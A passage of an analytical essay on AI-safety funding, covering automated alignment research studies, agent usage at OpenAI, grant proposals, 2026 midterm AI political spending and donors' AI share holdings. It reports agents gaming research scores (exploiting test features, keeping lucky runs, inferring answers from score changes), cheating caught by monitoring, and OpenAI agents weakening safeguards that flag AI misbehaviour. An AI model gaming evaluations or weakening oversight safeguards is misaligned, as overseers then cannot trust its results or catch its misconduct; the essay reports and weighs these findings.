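|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.12 | 3.4 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 5.6 |
| 3 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 0.3 |

For the harder problem, a factor of just under 2.1 is enough to switch the answer from leveraging to hedging. For the easier problem, a factor of 5 switches the answer from hedging to leveraging, because researchers would probably succeed without the donor.

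The table assumes that all the money is usable. It also counts work done before the agents existed as if the agents had sped it up, which is too generous. The factor compares the two worlds, not AI with people. Donors in the slow world will also be able to hire agents, and they would have longer to do so. An experiment in 2026 can show how much research the agents produce per dollar, and on what kinds of problem, but it can't measure the factor directly.

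### The April experiment

People may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Researchers study a small version of this problem, called weak-to-strong supervision, by having a weak AI model teach a stronger one. The measure of success is the "performance gap recovered", or PGR:

PGR = (strong model taught by the weak one − weak model) / (strong model taught with correct answers − weak model)

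Suppose the weak model is right 60% of the time. If the strong model would reach 80% when trained on correct answers but reaches 65% when trained on the weak model's answers, the PGR is 0.25.

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents look for better ways to do this. The main task was to judge which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier work, and their best PGR was 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel, each starting from a different, deliberately vague direction. They proposed ideas, ran experiments and shared results on a forum. Within five more days, they reached a PGR of 0.97. This took 800 agent-hours and cost about $18,000 for AI use and model training, or $22 per agent-hour.

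At $150 an hour, the rate Anthropic paid human participants in a later study, two people working eight hours a day for a week would cost $16,800. So the agents cost about as much as the people and closed four times as much of the gap. The comparison somewhat overstates the agents' advantage, since the people were tuning existing methods and the $18,000 doesn't include the work of designing the task.

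The agents could also submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, so the test scores guided their search. Results on new tasks are a better measure of what they achieved. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method reached 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on coding, the latter still twice the human baseline. The second-best reached 0.75 on maths but worsened performance on coding.

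When the researchers tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training systems, it improved the score by half a point, which was within the noise. Anthropic's summary calls this the agents' most effective method, but the full report gives it a PGR of 0.78, which wasn't the highest, so the best method might still have worked. Wen and colleagues suspected that they had set up the test poorly, but they also found that the agents tended to exploit features of the particular models and data they were working with.

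Some agents gamed the score. On the maths task, one noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct, so it ignored the weak teacher. On the coding task, agents ran the programs to see which ones worked. Others kept the luckiest of many random training runs, or worked out the correct answers by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score. Anthropic caught and disqualified these entries, but the researchers had not foreseen the tricks, and agents found new ones after each fix.

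### Fixing known faults

The next study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, published in August, dealt with problems closer to those AI companies face. Chen, Wen and Kirchner chose ten faults that existing tests can measure, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users at the expense of the truth) and falling for jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards.

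For each fault, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, wrote up a training method and used it on a small open model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program then used three to five tests to measure how much of the gap to a perfect score the method had closed. The researchers combined the results so that a method scored zero overall if it failed to improve the score on even one test. The agents weren't allowed to copy behaviour from a stronger model, and the program rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

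The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the fault. They also worked on a test the agents never saw and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

For comparison, 28 safety researchers had up to eight hours to devise methods for seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. If all five agents worked throughout, they would have cost about $130 at the study's rate of $4 per agent-hour, while eight hours of a researcher's time cost $1,200. The $4 rate excludes the chips used for training, which the $22 rate in April's study included, so the difference doesn't show that agents became cheaper.

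The agents made roughly 150 scored attempts at each fault, while the people couldn't test and revise their ideas. Because the scores are noisy, the best of 150 will overstate how well a method works. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception and people closed 20%, but the human figure is an average across six researchers' ideas. Claude's best method was only 20% better than the best human one. Chen and colleagues see a division of labour rather than a direct contest, with people choosing the tests, agents finding promising methods and people refining them.

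The fixes may also have had side effects. Scores for following instructions fell for all ten faults, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. The methods still passed because the check could reliably detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points.

Monitoring found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agents had retrained the same model to try to get a better score by chance. None of these attempts became a reported result. Chen and colleagues warn that an agent trying harder to avoid detection could do worse damage.

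A final experiment came closer to what an AI company would need. Claude Sonnet 5 tried to improve an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8, from before most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, it tested more than 50 solutions and closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released model. This is more encouraging than April's attempt on Sonnet 4. However, the researchers used the same kind of automated audit to guide the search and judge the result, and they didn't test whether the improvement would survive further training on other tasks.

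### What agents do at OpenAI

Both Anthropic studies used problems the researchers chose because a computer could score them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 18, 2026) covers the work its researchers actually give to agents. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the share of tasks agents completed without human help changed as follows.

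| Time a person would need | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Researchers may have learned which tasks to hand over, so better models don't necessarily explain the whole increase. Success also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models.

The median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day in October, valued at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the 90th percentile was $23,000. An earlier instalment of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, put the median for mid-August at just over $600 a day.

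Judging by these sums, existing staff could spend a lot of money on AI. If 1,400 safety workers, one estimate of the field's size, each used $2,400 of AI a day for 220 days a year, they would spend about $740 million. That is close to three-quarters of what Coefficient Giving expected to spend on AI grants from its main donors in 2026.

High spending doesn't prove that the work is worth the price, because OpenAI supplies its own AI and its researchers don't pay customer prices. A better sign of value is OpenAI's survey of 101 people, reported in The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). The median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents, though the question was hypothetical.

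### Grants of $100 million

Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research wants funders to enable this kind of spending outside AI companies. He argues in *There should be $100M grants to automate AI safety* that timelines are probably short, that the field should spend $1 billion to $50 billion a year within two or three years, and that ordinary grants can't grow that fast.

Under the proposal, a group first has to show that spending more money on its automated process produces more safety. The funder and the group agree in advance on what would count as evidence, such as a graph of spending against the number of serious, distinct faults found. The grants then grow in stages.

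| Stage | Running the process | Staff and other costs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show that it scales | $3 million | $2 million | $5 million |
| Extend the result | $10 million | $4 million | $14 million |
| Run it at full size | $100 million | $8 million | $108 million |

Staff and other costs fall from 40% of the first grant to 7% of the last, so a grantmaker could allocate $108 million with one decision. Hobbhahn thinks the last stage could follow the second within a few months. But the first stage might take a year, so a funder who waits for a boom before starting could miss the chance to spend the profits.

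Hobbhahn considers monitoring AI agents the most obvious candidate. One AI can try to cause harm undetected while another tries to catch it, and both can improve over many rounds. Apollo works on monitoring and is building a product around it, so it could benefit from such grants.

The Anthropic studies are weaker support for grants of this size than they may seem. They achieved a lot with very little money, but the agents in the April study had already scored 0.97 out of a possible 1, so spending another $18,000 on the same task could have raised the score by at most 0.03. A funder would need about 55,000 studies of that size to spend $1 billion. No published experiment has yet shown a safety process that keeps improving as spending rises to $100 million.

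### Four objections

One objection is that a process can raise its score without making AI safer. Hobbhahn accepts this risk and would end a grant if it happened. A reader replied that $100 million is a considerable part of all the money available for reducing existential risk from AI, so a high score would have to mean solving a considerable part of the problem. Few existing tests come close to meeting that standard.

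People also have to check the results. Wen and colleagues spent far less time understanding the agents' methods than they would have needed to invent them. Even so, if each $18,000 study took an expert 40 hours to check, checking $1 billion worth of studies would occupy about 1,100 people for a year, most of the estimated safety workforce. If each study were ten times as large and took no longer to check, about 110 people would be enough. Large sums are therefore much easier to use on a few big problems than on thousands of small ones.

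Work by better agents still needs checking. In October, a day after releasing them, OpenAI withdrew three of its AI-generated mathematics manuscripts because of a sign error. Many of the other results came with formal proofs that a computer can verify, but nothing similar exists for a claim that a model is honest. Agents can also interfere with the checks. EconoTimes reports that two of OpenAI's internal agents weakened safeguards meant to flag bad behaviour by AI.

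A third difficulty is that the same labour speeds up capabilities research. At Anthropic, Claude led 26% of AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Capabilities researchers usually get clearer feedback, so they may gain more from agents than safety researchers do. Faster capabilities progress would leave less time to use the donor's money, even as each hour of AI labour achieved more. Some safety grants could add to the problem, since an agent that reasons better about alignment may also reason better about how to build stronger AI. Hobbhahn suggests that grantees publish such work cautiously and stop if it helps capabilities more than safety.

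Finally, outsiders may not have the best models. Another reader asked what an independent group could offer that a team inside Anthropic or OpenAI could not, since the companies have unreleased models and a lot of computing power. The main experiments in the August study used open models as subjects, and Anthropic has published the code, so an outside group with enough money could run similar experiments. But only Anthropic could have run the last experiment, which needed an unfinished version of Opus 4.8. Outsiders can still compare models from different companies and check the companies' claims about their own work.

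Outside access to the best models could get worse as models become more dangerous. In August, OpenAI found early evidence that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities and confined work on it to more secure research environments. If AI progress is fast and companies keep their strongest models internal for longer, outside donors will have to rely on weaker ones just when the best agents would be most useful.

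### Buy compute now or hold the money?

At April's price of $22 per agent-hour, $1 million buys about 45,000 hours of AI research. If the same research costs a quarter as much in two years and a donor's money grows by 20% in that time, the donor could then buy 4.8 times as much. Waiting would be better if more than 21% of the money were still usable. Human researchers' salaries are unlikely to fall like this, so the case for saving is stronger for automated research than for ordinary grants.

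But some work is valuable because it happens early. *We should try to automate AI safety work asap*, also from Apollo, argues that safety researchers should use each generation of AI to make the next one safer. It recommends setting up procedures in advance so that researchers can use a new model the day it comes out. For example, a group could prepare tests of whether a model is trustworthy enough to monitor other models, then use a new model as a monitor as soon as it passes. Better physical security and changes in a company's habits could still take months or years, however much AI labour is available.

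So it makes sense to pay people to design problems and tests now, and to keep most of the money for running them later. In Hobbhahn's example, the first two stages cost $19 million of the $127 million total, or 15%. A small donor could contribute to the early stages and leave the last one to funders with fortunes from AI.

Holding money has its own risk, because computing power may become scarce in a boom. OpenAI expects computing power to matter more as other bottlenecks ease. In the week after the new restrictions on Astra in August, the computing power OpenAI used for one kind of training on Astra-class models fell by 59%, but other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity. Safety groups would be bidding against companies that can quickly find uses for almost any chips they get.

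If the donor's AI shares triple in value and the price of computing power also triples, the donor can buy only as much computing power as before. A donor who held an index fund instead could buy less. Chip makers' shares might therefore be a useful hedge for someone who plans to buy computing power, even if the rest of the case for mission hedging fails.

A group could instead reserve computing power in advance at a fixed price. This protects the group more directly, but wastes money if it has no good experiments ready or if prices fall. Buying chips is riskier still, because they become outdated quickly. The group could also use them only for models that developers have released for anyone to run, and would still depend on Anthropic for access to Claude.

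### Problems without a score

Anthropic called its April task "unusually well-suited to automation". Many alignment problems have no agreed measure of success, and nobody has built tests for some faults because they are too new or were too minor in weaker models. A model that behaves well until it has a chance to seize power could get a perfect score on every test in the August study, and agents that look only for higher scores would have no basis for rejecting it.

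Even measurable problems may become slower to study. The August agents could try about 150 methods because each took only half an hour to train. If a fault appeared only after an AI had worked on a task for two days, five agents would need about 60 days to make 150 attempts. That delay could use up much of the time left if AI progress is fast, though it matters little if progress is slow.

Anthropic hopes that progress on weak-to-strong supervision will help with work that is harder to measure, because the same methods could train agents to judge that work. That would be a major advance, but the method the researchers tried on Sonnet 4 gave no clear improvement. Hobbhahn finds that models are surprisingly bad at conceptual research and often seem to settle for any answer rather than look for a good one. In November, people at OpenAI made similar complaints about agents' research judgement,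 although they also credited the company's Codex agent with helping to produce key ideas behind GPT-6.2 Astra. Agents may soon have good ideas about problems that have no score, but people would still need a way to recognise those ideas.

This kind of work could show whether cheap AI labour favours hedging. Suppose half the cost of making AI safe goes on problems that agents can score and half on problems they can't, and that safety requires solving both. If agents make the first half five times cheaper and leave the second unchanged, a dollar buys only 1.67 times as much complete safety work. Even if the first half became free, a dollar would buy only twice as much, slightly less than the factor of about 2.1 that a hedger needs with the harder problem.

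## Election and lobbying records: what political money buys as AI speeds up

If AI agents can't solve the hardest safety problems in time, a law could give people more time to work on them. It might require outside tests of the strongest models, for example, or make companies wait before training the next one. Donors can fund a campaign for such a law within weeks, so political spending might be a good use of money from a late rise in AI shares.

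### What fast progress does to political money

Voters and legislators pay more attention to AI as it changes more of their lives, and the first major laws about it may last for decades. Anthropic (2026) gave a similar reason for a political donation in February, writing that the window to get policy right was closing. A dollar that helps shape a law while legislators are drafting it could do far more good than a dollar spent in a year with little AI legislation.

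Public concern might also make the donor's money unnecessary, because legislators may act without a campaign if voters are already angry. Money is still useful if legislators would otherwise pass the wrong law, such as one that limits data centres but requires no safety tests. It is much less useful if officials come to see AI mainly as a race against China, because they may then ignore domestic campaigns.

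AI investors also get richer in a boom and can spend more against regulation. Economists have a simple model of such contests. If the safety side spends S and its opponents spend O, the safety side's share of influence is

S / (S + O)

and an extra dollar on the safety side adds O / (S + O)² to that share. If both sides start with equal budgets, the value of an extra dollar changes as follows.

| | Value of an extra safety dollar, compared with now |
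|---|---|
| Opponents' spending triples | 0.75 |
| Allies' spending triples | 0.25 |
| Both triple | 0.33 |

In this model, rich allies reduce the value of a donor's dollar more than rich opponents do. A boom would probably enrich both, since AI fortunes pay for much of the spending on each side. In the earlier $1 million example, AI shares triple in the fast world and halve in the slow one. If political budgets change by the same factors, an extra dollar buys a third as much influence as today in the fast world and twice as much in the slow one. The donor should then prefer the index fund unless influence over AI policy matters more than six times as much in the fast world as in the slow one.

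The election calendar is a separate problem because Americans elect a new House of Representatives every two years, however fast AI advances.

Suppose new members need eight months after an election to affect the law, two to take office and six to pass a bill. Suppose also that AI shares jump at a random point in the election cycle. An election then has a 67% chance of coming soon enough to help if the transition follows two years after the jump, and a 17% chance if it follows after one year. A campaign to persuade current members can start at once.

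### Which channels can use a late windfall

American law treats gifts to candidates very differently from gifts to outside groups.

| Channel | Main restriction | Could it use $1 million within a month? |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate's campaign | $7,000 per donor for the primary and general election together | No |
| Super PAC, which spends independently on elections | Can't coordinate its ads with the candidate | Yes, near an election |
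| Lobbying group, or 501(c)(4) | Donors get no tax deduction, and elections can't be its main activity | Yes, at any time |
| Charity, or 501(c)(3) | Can't support candidates and can do only limited lobbying | Yes for research and education, only partly for lobbying |

Campaigns can spend direct gifts on whatever they need most, including staff and rallies. By the end of March, Anthropic employees had made 302 such gifts worth more than $880,000, according to Transformer's *AI safety's 'hard money' may be its secret weapon in the midterms*. Candidates also get cheaper television rates in the weeks before an election, while super PACs pay whatever the station charges. But each donor can give a campaign at most $7,000, so a campaign needs 143 donors at the limit to raise $1 million. The cap also makes hedging pointless for this kind of giving, because a donor who can afford $7,000 whether AI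 progress is fast or slow gains nothing from being richer in one case.

Super PACs have no such cap and can use money quickly. Citation Needed's *Public First*, part of writer Molly White's tracker of federal filings, lists about $2.1 million in gifts from four Anthropic employees between June 8 and June 11. The gifts went to a network that was spending heavily on a primary held on June 23. Very little safety research could have started in the two weeks before the vote.

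According to Transformer, a donor can give shares to a lobbying group without paying capital gains tax, which isn't true of gifts to campaigns. For a high earner in California whose shares cost almost nothing, that tax can be about 37% of their value. Shares worth $1 million would therefore provide $1 million for a lobbying group but only about $630,000 for a super PAC.

Money in a donor-advised fund is harder to use for politics, because the fund can pay only for charitable purposes. It can't support a candidate or a super PAC, and charities have strict limits on lobbying. Under the spending test that many charities choose, a charity can spend 20% of its first $500,000 on lobbying and smaller fractions of the rest, up to $1 million a year. An AI employee who moves all their shares into such a fund for the tax deduction therefore gives up most political uses of the money. Foreign citizens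 who aren't permanent residents can't give to American election campaigns.

### The two networks

Most of the 2026 fight was between Leading the Future, which wants light federal regulation that overrides state laws, and Public First, which wants stronger safeguards. Each has one super PAC for Democrats and another for Republicans. Meta and Google also funded super PACs in state politics, according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026).

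The Leading the Future network raised $80.8 million and spent $37.3 million on 50 races, according to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, together gave another $25 million. Stan (2026) reported in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that the network still had just over $20 million after the election.

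The unspent $20 million weakens the argument that a boom would let the industry overwhelm its critics with spending. Leading the Future's donors could already have given far more, and its strategists chose not to spend all they had. If opponents' budgets depend on how useful they think the spending is, a rise in AI shares may change those budgets less than in the contest model.

Anthropic gave Public First's lobbying group, Public First Action, $20 million in February and again in July. Anthropic (2026) says that both gifts were only for public education and policy work and can't be used to influence any candidate's election, though news reports often describe them as election money. Public First Action also had other large donors. By the end of June, when Anthropic had given only the first $20 million, the group had raised more than $80 million, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public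 First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026).

A restricted gift can still help with elections indirectly by paying for policy work, which leaves other donors' money free for elections. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reports that Public First Action moved nearly $10 million to its super PAC for Democrats in the second quarter. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, separately gave $1 million to the Public First super PAC, which can spend it on elections.

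### Alex Bores and the other races

Both networks spent more on Alex Bores's Democratic primary for a Manhattan congressional seat than on any other race. Bores, a New York state legislator, had co-written the RAISE Act, the state's AI safety law. Leading the Future spent $8.2 million against him, and Public First spent $13.2 million supporting him. Allied groups brought the supporting total to about $19 million, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026).

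Leading the Future opposed Bores, who lost to Micah Lasher. Lasher won 39% of the vote, helped by $10 million from former mayor Michael Bloomberg. But Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and promised to pursue the same AI regulation as Bores, so Bores's defeat did not stop the policy that Leading the Future opposed.

The candidates' similarity also limits what Public First's money could have achieved. If they would have voted differently on 5% of AI bills, a campaign that raised Bores's chance of winning by 20 percentage points would have had only a 1% chance of changing the vote on an average AI bill. Bores might have done more than Lasher to write bills and persuade colleagues, but $13.2 million is a lot to pay for that difference.

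The other races with notable results were smaller.

| Race | Industry side | Safety side | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | $5.2 million for Darline Graham (R) | None reported | Graham lost |
| North Carolina, 1st District | $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (R) in the primary | $612,000 against Buckhout in the general election | Buckhout lost |
| Colorado, 8th District | None reported | $600,000 against Gabe Evans (R) | Evans lost |
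| Alabama, 2nd District | None reported | $960,000 for Rhett Marques (R) in the primary | Marques lost the general election |
| Nebraska, Senate | None reported | $263,000 for Pete Ricketts (R) in the primary | Ricketts won |

The South Carolina total comes from the later tracker, and the rest come from White (2026), *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*. The safety money in North Carolina came from the Guardrails Alliance, a separate group of workers and activists. Crypto groups also spent $13.5 million on Ricketts's side in Nebraska, so Public First can take little credit for that win.

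Both networks spent mainly on primaries. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, found that only 5% of AI groups' direct spending up to late October went to contested general elections, and suggested that the groups had noticed how unpopular AI was. The winner in South Carolina had called Graham "Data Center Darline". In October, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

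### Why winning and losing prove little

A network that mostly backs likely winners will have a high win rate even if its money has no effect. If it supports 20 candidates who each have a 95% chance of winning without its help and five who each have a 50% chance, it should expect to win 86% of its races.

The crypto industry's Fairshake network, which Leading the Future copied, shows how large this effect can be. A spokesman told an industry newsletter that Fairshake's candidates had won about 92% of their races. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, separated the races by how competitive they were and found that Fairshake's side won all 74 races where it backed a clear or likely favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive races.

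Losses are also hard to interpret, because groups may spend the most on candidates in trouble. Half of Leading the Future's spending supported Republicans, who did badly across the country in 2026. Rich donors with no particular interest in AI lost too. Gioino (2026), in *This might just be the biggest defeat for big money in politics*, reports that Elon Musk's candidate lost in Texas and that the billionaires Vivek Ramaswamy and Rick Jackson lost their own races.

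It is also unclear whether the industry's $8.2 million hurt Bores in the primary or helped him. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group that favours AI regulation, told Axios (*AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, 2026) that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and that the backlash had brought him within a few thousand votes of winning. But Public First and its allies were spending more than twice as much as the industry to promote him at the same time, and Calvin had a reason to blame the industry.

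Voters also weren't necessarily choosing between AI policies. Fortune (2026) reports that AI and crypto groups' ads in the Illinois primaries only occasionally alluded to their industries and mostly promised to oppose President Trump and support liberal policies. In a survey of more than 6,000 people, cited by Rogelberg in June, AI ranked 29th of 39 issues in importance, although its importance had risen more than any other issue's.

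### What experiments say about campaigns

Political scientists get around these problems by choosing at random which voters a campaign contacts. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman (2018), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, combined 40 such experiments with nine of their own. Their best estimate was that contact had, on average, no effect on which candidate people chose in general elections. Campaigns could persuade people months before the vote, but the effect faded. They could also sometimes persuade people when a candidate held an unusually unpopular position and the campaign had worked hard to find persuadable voters.

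Most of these experiments tested letters, phone calls and visits, so they are weaker evidence about television, on which super PACs spend heavily. In *The Effect of Television Advertising in United States Elections*, Sides, Vavreck and Warshaw (2022) compared places that saw different amounts of advertising and found that it shifted votes, much more in races for lower offices than in presidential ones. But Gerber, Gimpel and colleagues (2011), who had a Texas governor's campaign randomise where and when its ads ran, found large effects that had mostly disappeared within about a week.

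Because the effects of political ads fade quickly, a donor who sells AI shares three weeks before an election can still pay for ads when they matter most, and loses little by not having paid for any the year before.

Campaign money is more likely to sway voters in primaries than in general elections. All the candidates in a primary belong to the same party, so voters can't choose by party, and they often know little about anyone on the ballot. Kalla and Broockman found signs that campaigns persuade voters in primaries and on ballot measures. This evidence suggests the AI networks were right to favour primaries, although in the largest one they spent much of their money offsetting each other's spending.

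The closeness of the race matters even more. Steven Levitt (1994) studied House elections in which the same two candidates faced each other more than once, which removes most of the effect of who the candidates are. An extra $100,000 of spending, in 1990 dollars, raised a candidate's vote share by less than a third of a percentage point. At today's prices, $1 million might therefore buy roughly one point.

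Suppose $1 million buys exactly one point of vote share, and the final margin typically differs from forecasts by about ten points. In an even race, the money then raises the chance of winning by about eight percentage points, so one extra seat costs around $12.5 million. If the candidate is 30 points behind or ahead, the same money changes the chance by only about 0.1 percentage points. As in the threshold model, the money is valuable only where the result is in doubt.

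Even $12.5 million buys only one of 435 votes in the House, but a network may hope to influence the other 434 as well. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that AI groups were partly signaling to other politicians what happens to those who regulate the industry. In White's view, Fairshake's influence in Congress depended heavily on politicians' fear of being targeted, and its losses have now weakened that fear.

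There is little sign that Leading the Future frightened politicians. Lasher kept the same position on AI as the group's main target, and in Utah, Doug Fiefia won a state senate seat after defying White House pressure to drop an AI transparency bill. These are only two politicians, though, and the record would not show those who quietly decided not to propose a bill.

### Ballot measures and lobbying

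Stan reports that voters opposed AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures in November. Experiments suggest that campaigns can change votes on ballot measures, but an extra dollar probably mattered little when one side won nearly everywhere. In *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, Chow (2026) also credits anger about data centres with helping Democrats win control of Congress.

This is the best evidence from 2026 that rapid AI growth changes politics, and the change happened mostly without help from safety donors. The political change could help the donors if legislators who oppose data centres also support tests of dangerous models. But many voters were worried about jobs or about what data centres would do to their area, and a company could satisfy them by building somewhere else.

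Lobbyists don't have to wait for an election, and money does buy access. In another experiment by Kalla and Broockman, published in 2016, a political group asked 191 congressional offices to meet with campaign donors. When the group revealed that they were donors, senior officials made themselves available more than three times as often as when it described them only as constituents.

Access may not change the law. *Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues, 2009) followed 98 issues in Washington and found little connection between which side had more resources and which side won. Defenders of the existing policy usually had the advantage. Karam Kang (2016) found that energy companies' lobbying had a very small effect on whether a policy passed, but so much money was at stake that the lobbying still earned them more than twice what they spent.

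Kang's result is encouraging for safety donors, who also hope to slightly change the chance of something very valuable. Baumgartner and colleagues' result implies that lobbying might do more good when AI progress is fast, if rapid change makes legislators willing to abandon existing policy. Neither study covered a period when the technology at issue was changing as fast as AI is now.

### What changed AI policy in 2026

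The most prominent steps towards slower or safer AI development had no visible connection to election spending. On July 28, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the American government to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. In September, Amodei called for a slowdown, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed the call. On September 29, AI companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported on December 3 that six companies had since agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year.

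A donor could not have bought any of these directly. The letter carried weight because its signers build AI, and Amodei's call carried weight because he runs a leading company. Political money may have helped indirectly, since Public First Action spent part of the year educating the public and White House officials could see an election approaching. No one has measured the effect of that money or of older grants, but the grants might deserve more credit if fellowships and safety research helped persuade some of the signers.

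The fast pace of AI was probably a more important cause than either. If so, money was worth more in 2026 only for donors who could add something to a change that was already happening. For example, they might have paid experts to draft the technical standards that auditors will use.

The Accord is voluntary, so people can still campaign for a law. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company uses a much stronger model to help build the next. The new Congress takes office in January 2027, so Anthropic employees who can sell most of their shares in May could still pay for lobbying on such a bill. That timing suits lobbying better than campaign ads, at least until the 2028 primaries.

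### One cycle, one speed

The midterm results, like the grantmakers' figures, all come from a time of fast AI progress. The 2024 election is a poor comparison because the two AI networks didn't exist yet, and the president, the economy and public opinion of AI were different.

The number of races adds little evidence either. AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 seats, but a national swing against Republicans affected many of them at once, so they amount to far fewer than 68 independent tests. Even within 2026, nobody knows what the money achieved, because the networks didn't choose their races at random.

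Election and lobbying records are better evidence of what share of the money can be used in time than of what each extra dollar achieves. Super PACs can use millions of dollars within two weeks of a vote, and lobbying groups can probably use large gifts at any time of year. A donor who expects a short gap between an AI boom and the transition would therefore avoid much of the delay that makes hedging unattractive for research grants. Whether a dollar would be worth more by the time it is donated is still a guess, and the contest model gives a reason to think it might be worth less.

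A network could collect better evidence in 2028 by choosing at random which areas see its ads. AI will have changed some of those areas much more than others, so researchers could check whether the ads work better where voters have seen more of AI's effects. Comparing towns would give only partial evidence about how the ads' effects depend on the overall speed of AI progress. The results would arrive in late 2028 at the earliest, which may be too late for a donor deciding what to hold now.

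## Donors' holdings: what a small funder should do when others own AI shares

A donor deciding what to hold now can at least look at what other safety donors hold. If most of them own AI shares, the field will have much more money if AI booms than if it doesn't. A small donor might then do more good by owning something else, even if safety work matters more when progress is fast.

### When the field is already hedged

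Suppose each doubling of the field's money does the same amount of good. The total good is then proportional to the logarithm of the money, and

value of an extra dollar = need / total funds

Need here means the good done by increasing the field's money by a given percentage. Suppose the field has $10 billion if AI progress is slow and $100 billion if it is fast. A dollar then does more good under fast progress only if need is more than ten times as great as under slow progress.

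In the earlier $1 million example, AI shares triple in the fast world and halve in the slow one, while the index fund doubles in the fast world and grows by half in the slow one. If need is four times as great in the fast world, the index fund does about 35% more good than the shares. If need is 20 times as great, the shares do 18% more good than the index fund.

The tenfold gap is only an illustration. If returns match those in the $1 million example and the rest of the field's money is in index funds, the gap depends on how much of the field's money is in AI shares.

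| Field's money in AI shares | How many times richer the field is in the fast world |
|---|---|
| None | 1.3 |
| Half | 2.5 |
| 80% | 4.0 |
| All | 6.0 |

The second column is also the break-even point for a marginal funder, a donor small enough to take everyone else's holdings as given. If 80% of the field's money is in AI shares, another donor's hedging helps only if need is more than four times as great in the fast world. The threshold is lower if returns diminish more slowly. With Cook and Corlouer's exponent of 0.3, it falls from 4 to about 2.6.

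*Uncorrelated investments for altruists*, which Dickens wrote before modelling AI, makes the general point with an example. Other donors hold shares and bonds that return 3% a year, and a small donor can buy an equally volatile asset that returns only 1% but moves independently of those holdings. Switching to it is still worth as much as a guaranteed 0.7% a year, because it sometimes gains when other donors have lost money.

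Taken literally, the argument leads to absurd portfolios. In *Asset allocation and leverage for altruists with constraints*, Dickens calculated the best holdings for a donor with 1% of all altruistic money. With no limit on short selling, the donor should short the market by 444 times their wealth to cancel out what everyone else owns, which would ruin them. But with volatility capped at 20% a year, taking other donors into account lowers the donor's return only from 9.2% to 8.9%, and their correlation with the market from 0.47 to 0.23. Dickens concluded that donors should consider both return and correlation, but put return first.

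### Who owns what

Fortune's *Meet the millennial Meta cofounder and ex-journalist wife* (2025) put Moskovitz and Tuna's fortune at $20 billion and valued the Anthropic stake they had moved into a nonprofit at $500 million. Jacobine's *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (2026) quotes a New York Times article that dates the transfer to early 2025 and says the stake would now be worth billions. The couple's spokesman would not name the nonprofit, so outsiders can't tell how much of the money is meant for AI safety.

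Anthropic was worth $61.5 billion in March 2025, and its listing price valued it at about 24 times that. If Fortune's $500 million figure dates from the transfer, the stake could now be worth up to roughly $12 billion. It could be worth as little as $3 billion if Fortune used a later valuation or if new share issues heavily diluted the stake.

Tallinn has not published the size of his stake. He has said that his policy of investing in AI and giving the proceeds to safety is correlated with Moskovitz's, and that his giving also depends on cryptocurrency prices.

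Anthropic's seven founders have started to diversify, but only slightly. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Here’s who’s getting the richest from Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO* that each sold about 3.38 million shares in the offering for roughly $280 million. Together they sold about 1.4% of their holdings for nearly $2 billion in cash.

Other staff own more than the founders do. The limit on their early sales, 315 million shares or 10% of their locked holdings, implies that current and former staff and other insiders hold around $260 billion of shares at the listing price. Employees have pledged only about $20 billion of that, before the company's match. According to Jack Lewars's *Most donors get risk wrong* (2026), when staff could sell in April, buyers couldn't get as many shares as they wanted. Keeping their shares has been profitable so far, but many future donors have chosen to stay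 concentrated in one company.

### How much might reach AI safety

The owners of this money will decide how much of it goes to AI safety. The percentages below are guesses, and the values are based on the listing price.

| Holding | Value | Share going to AI safety | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
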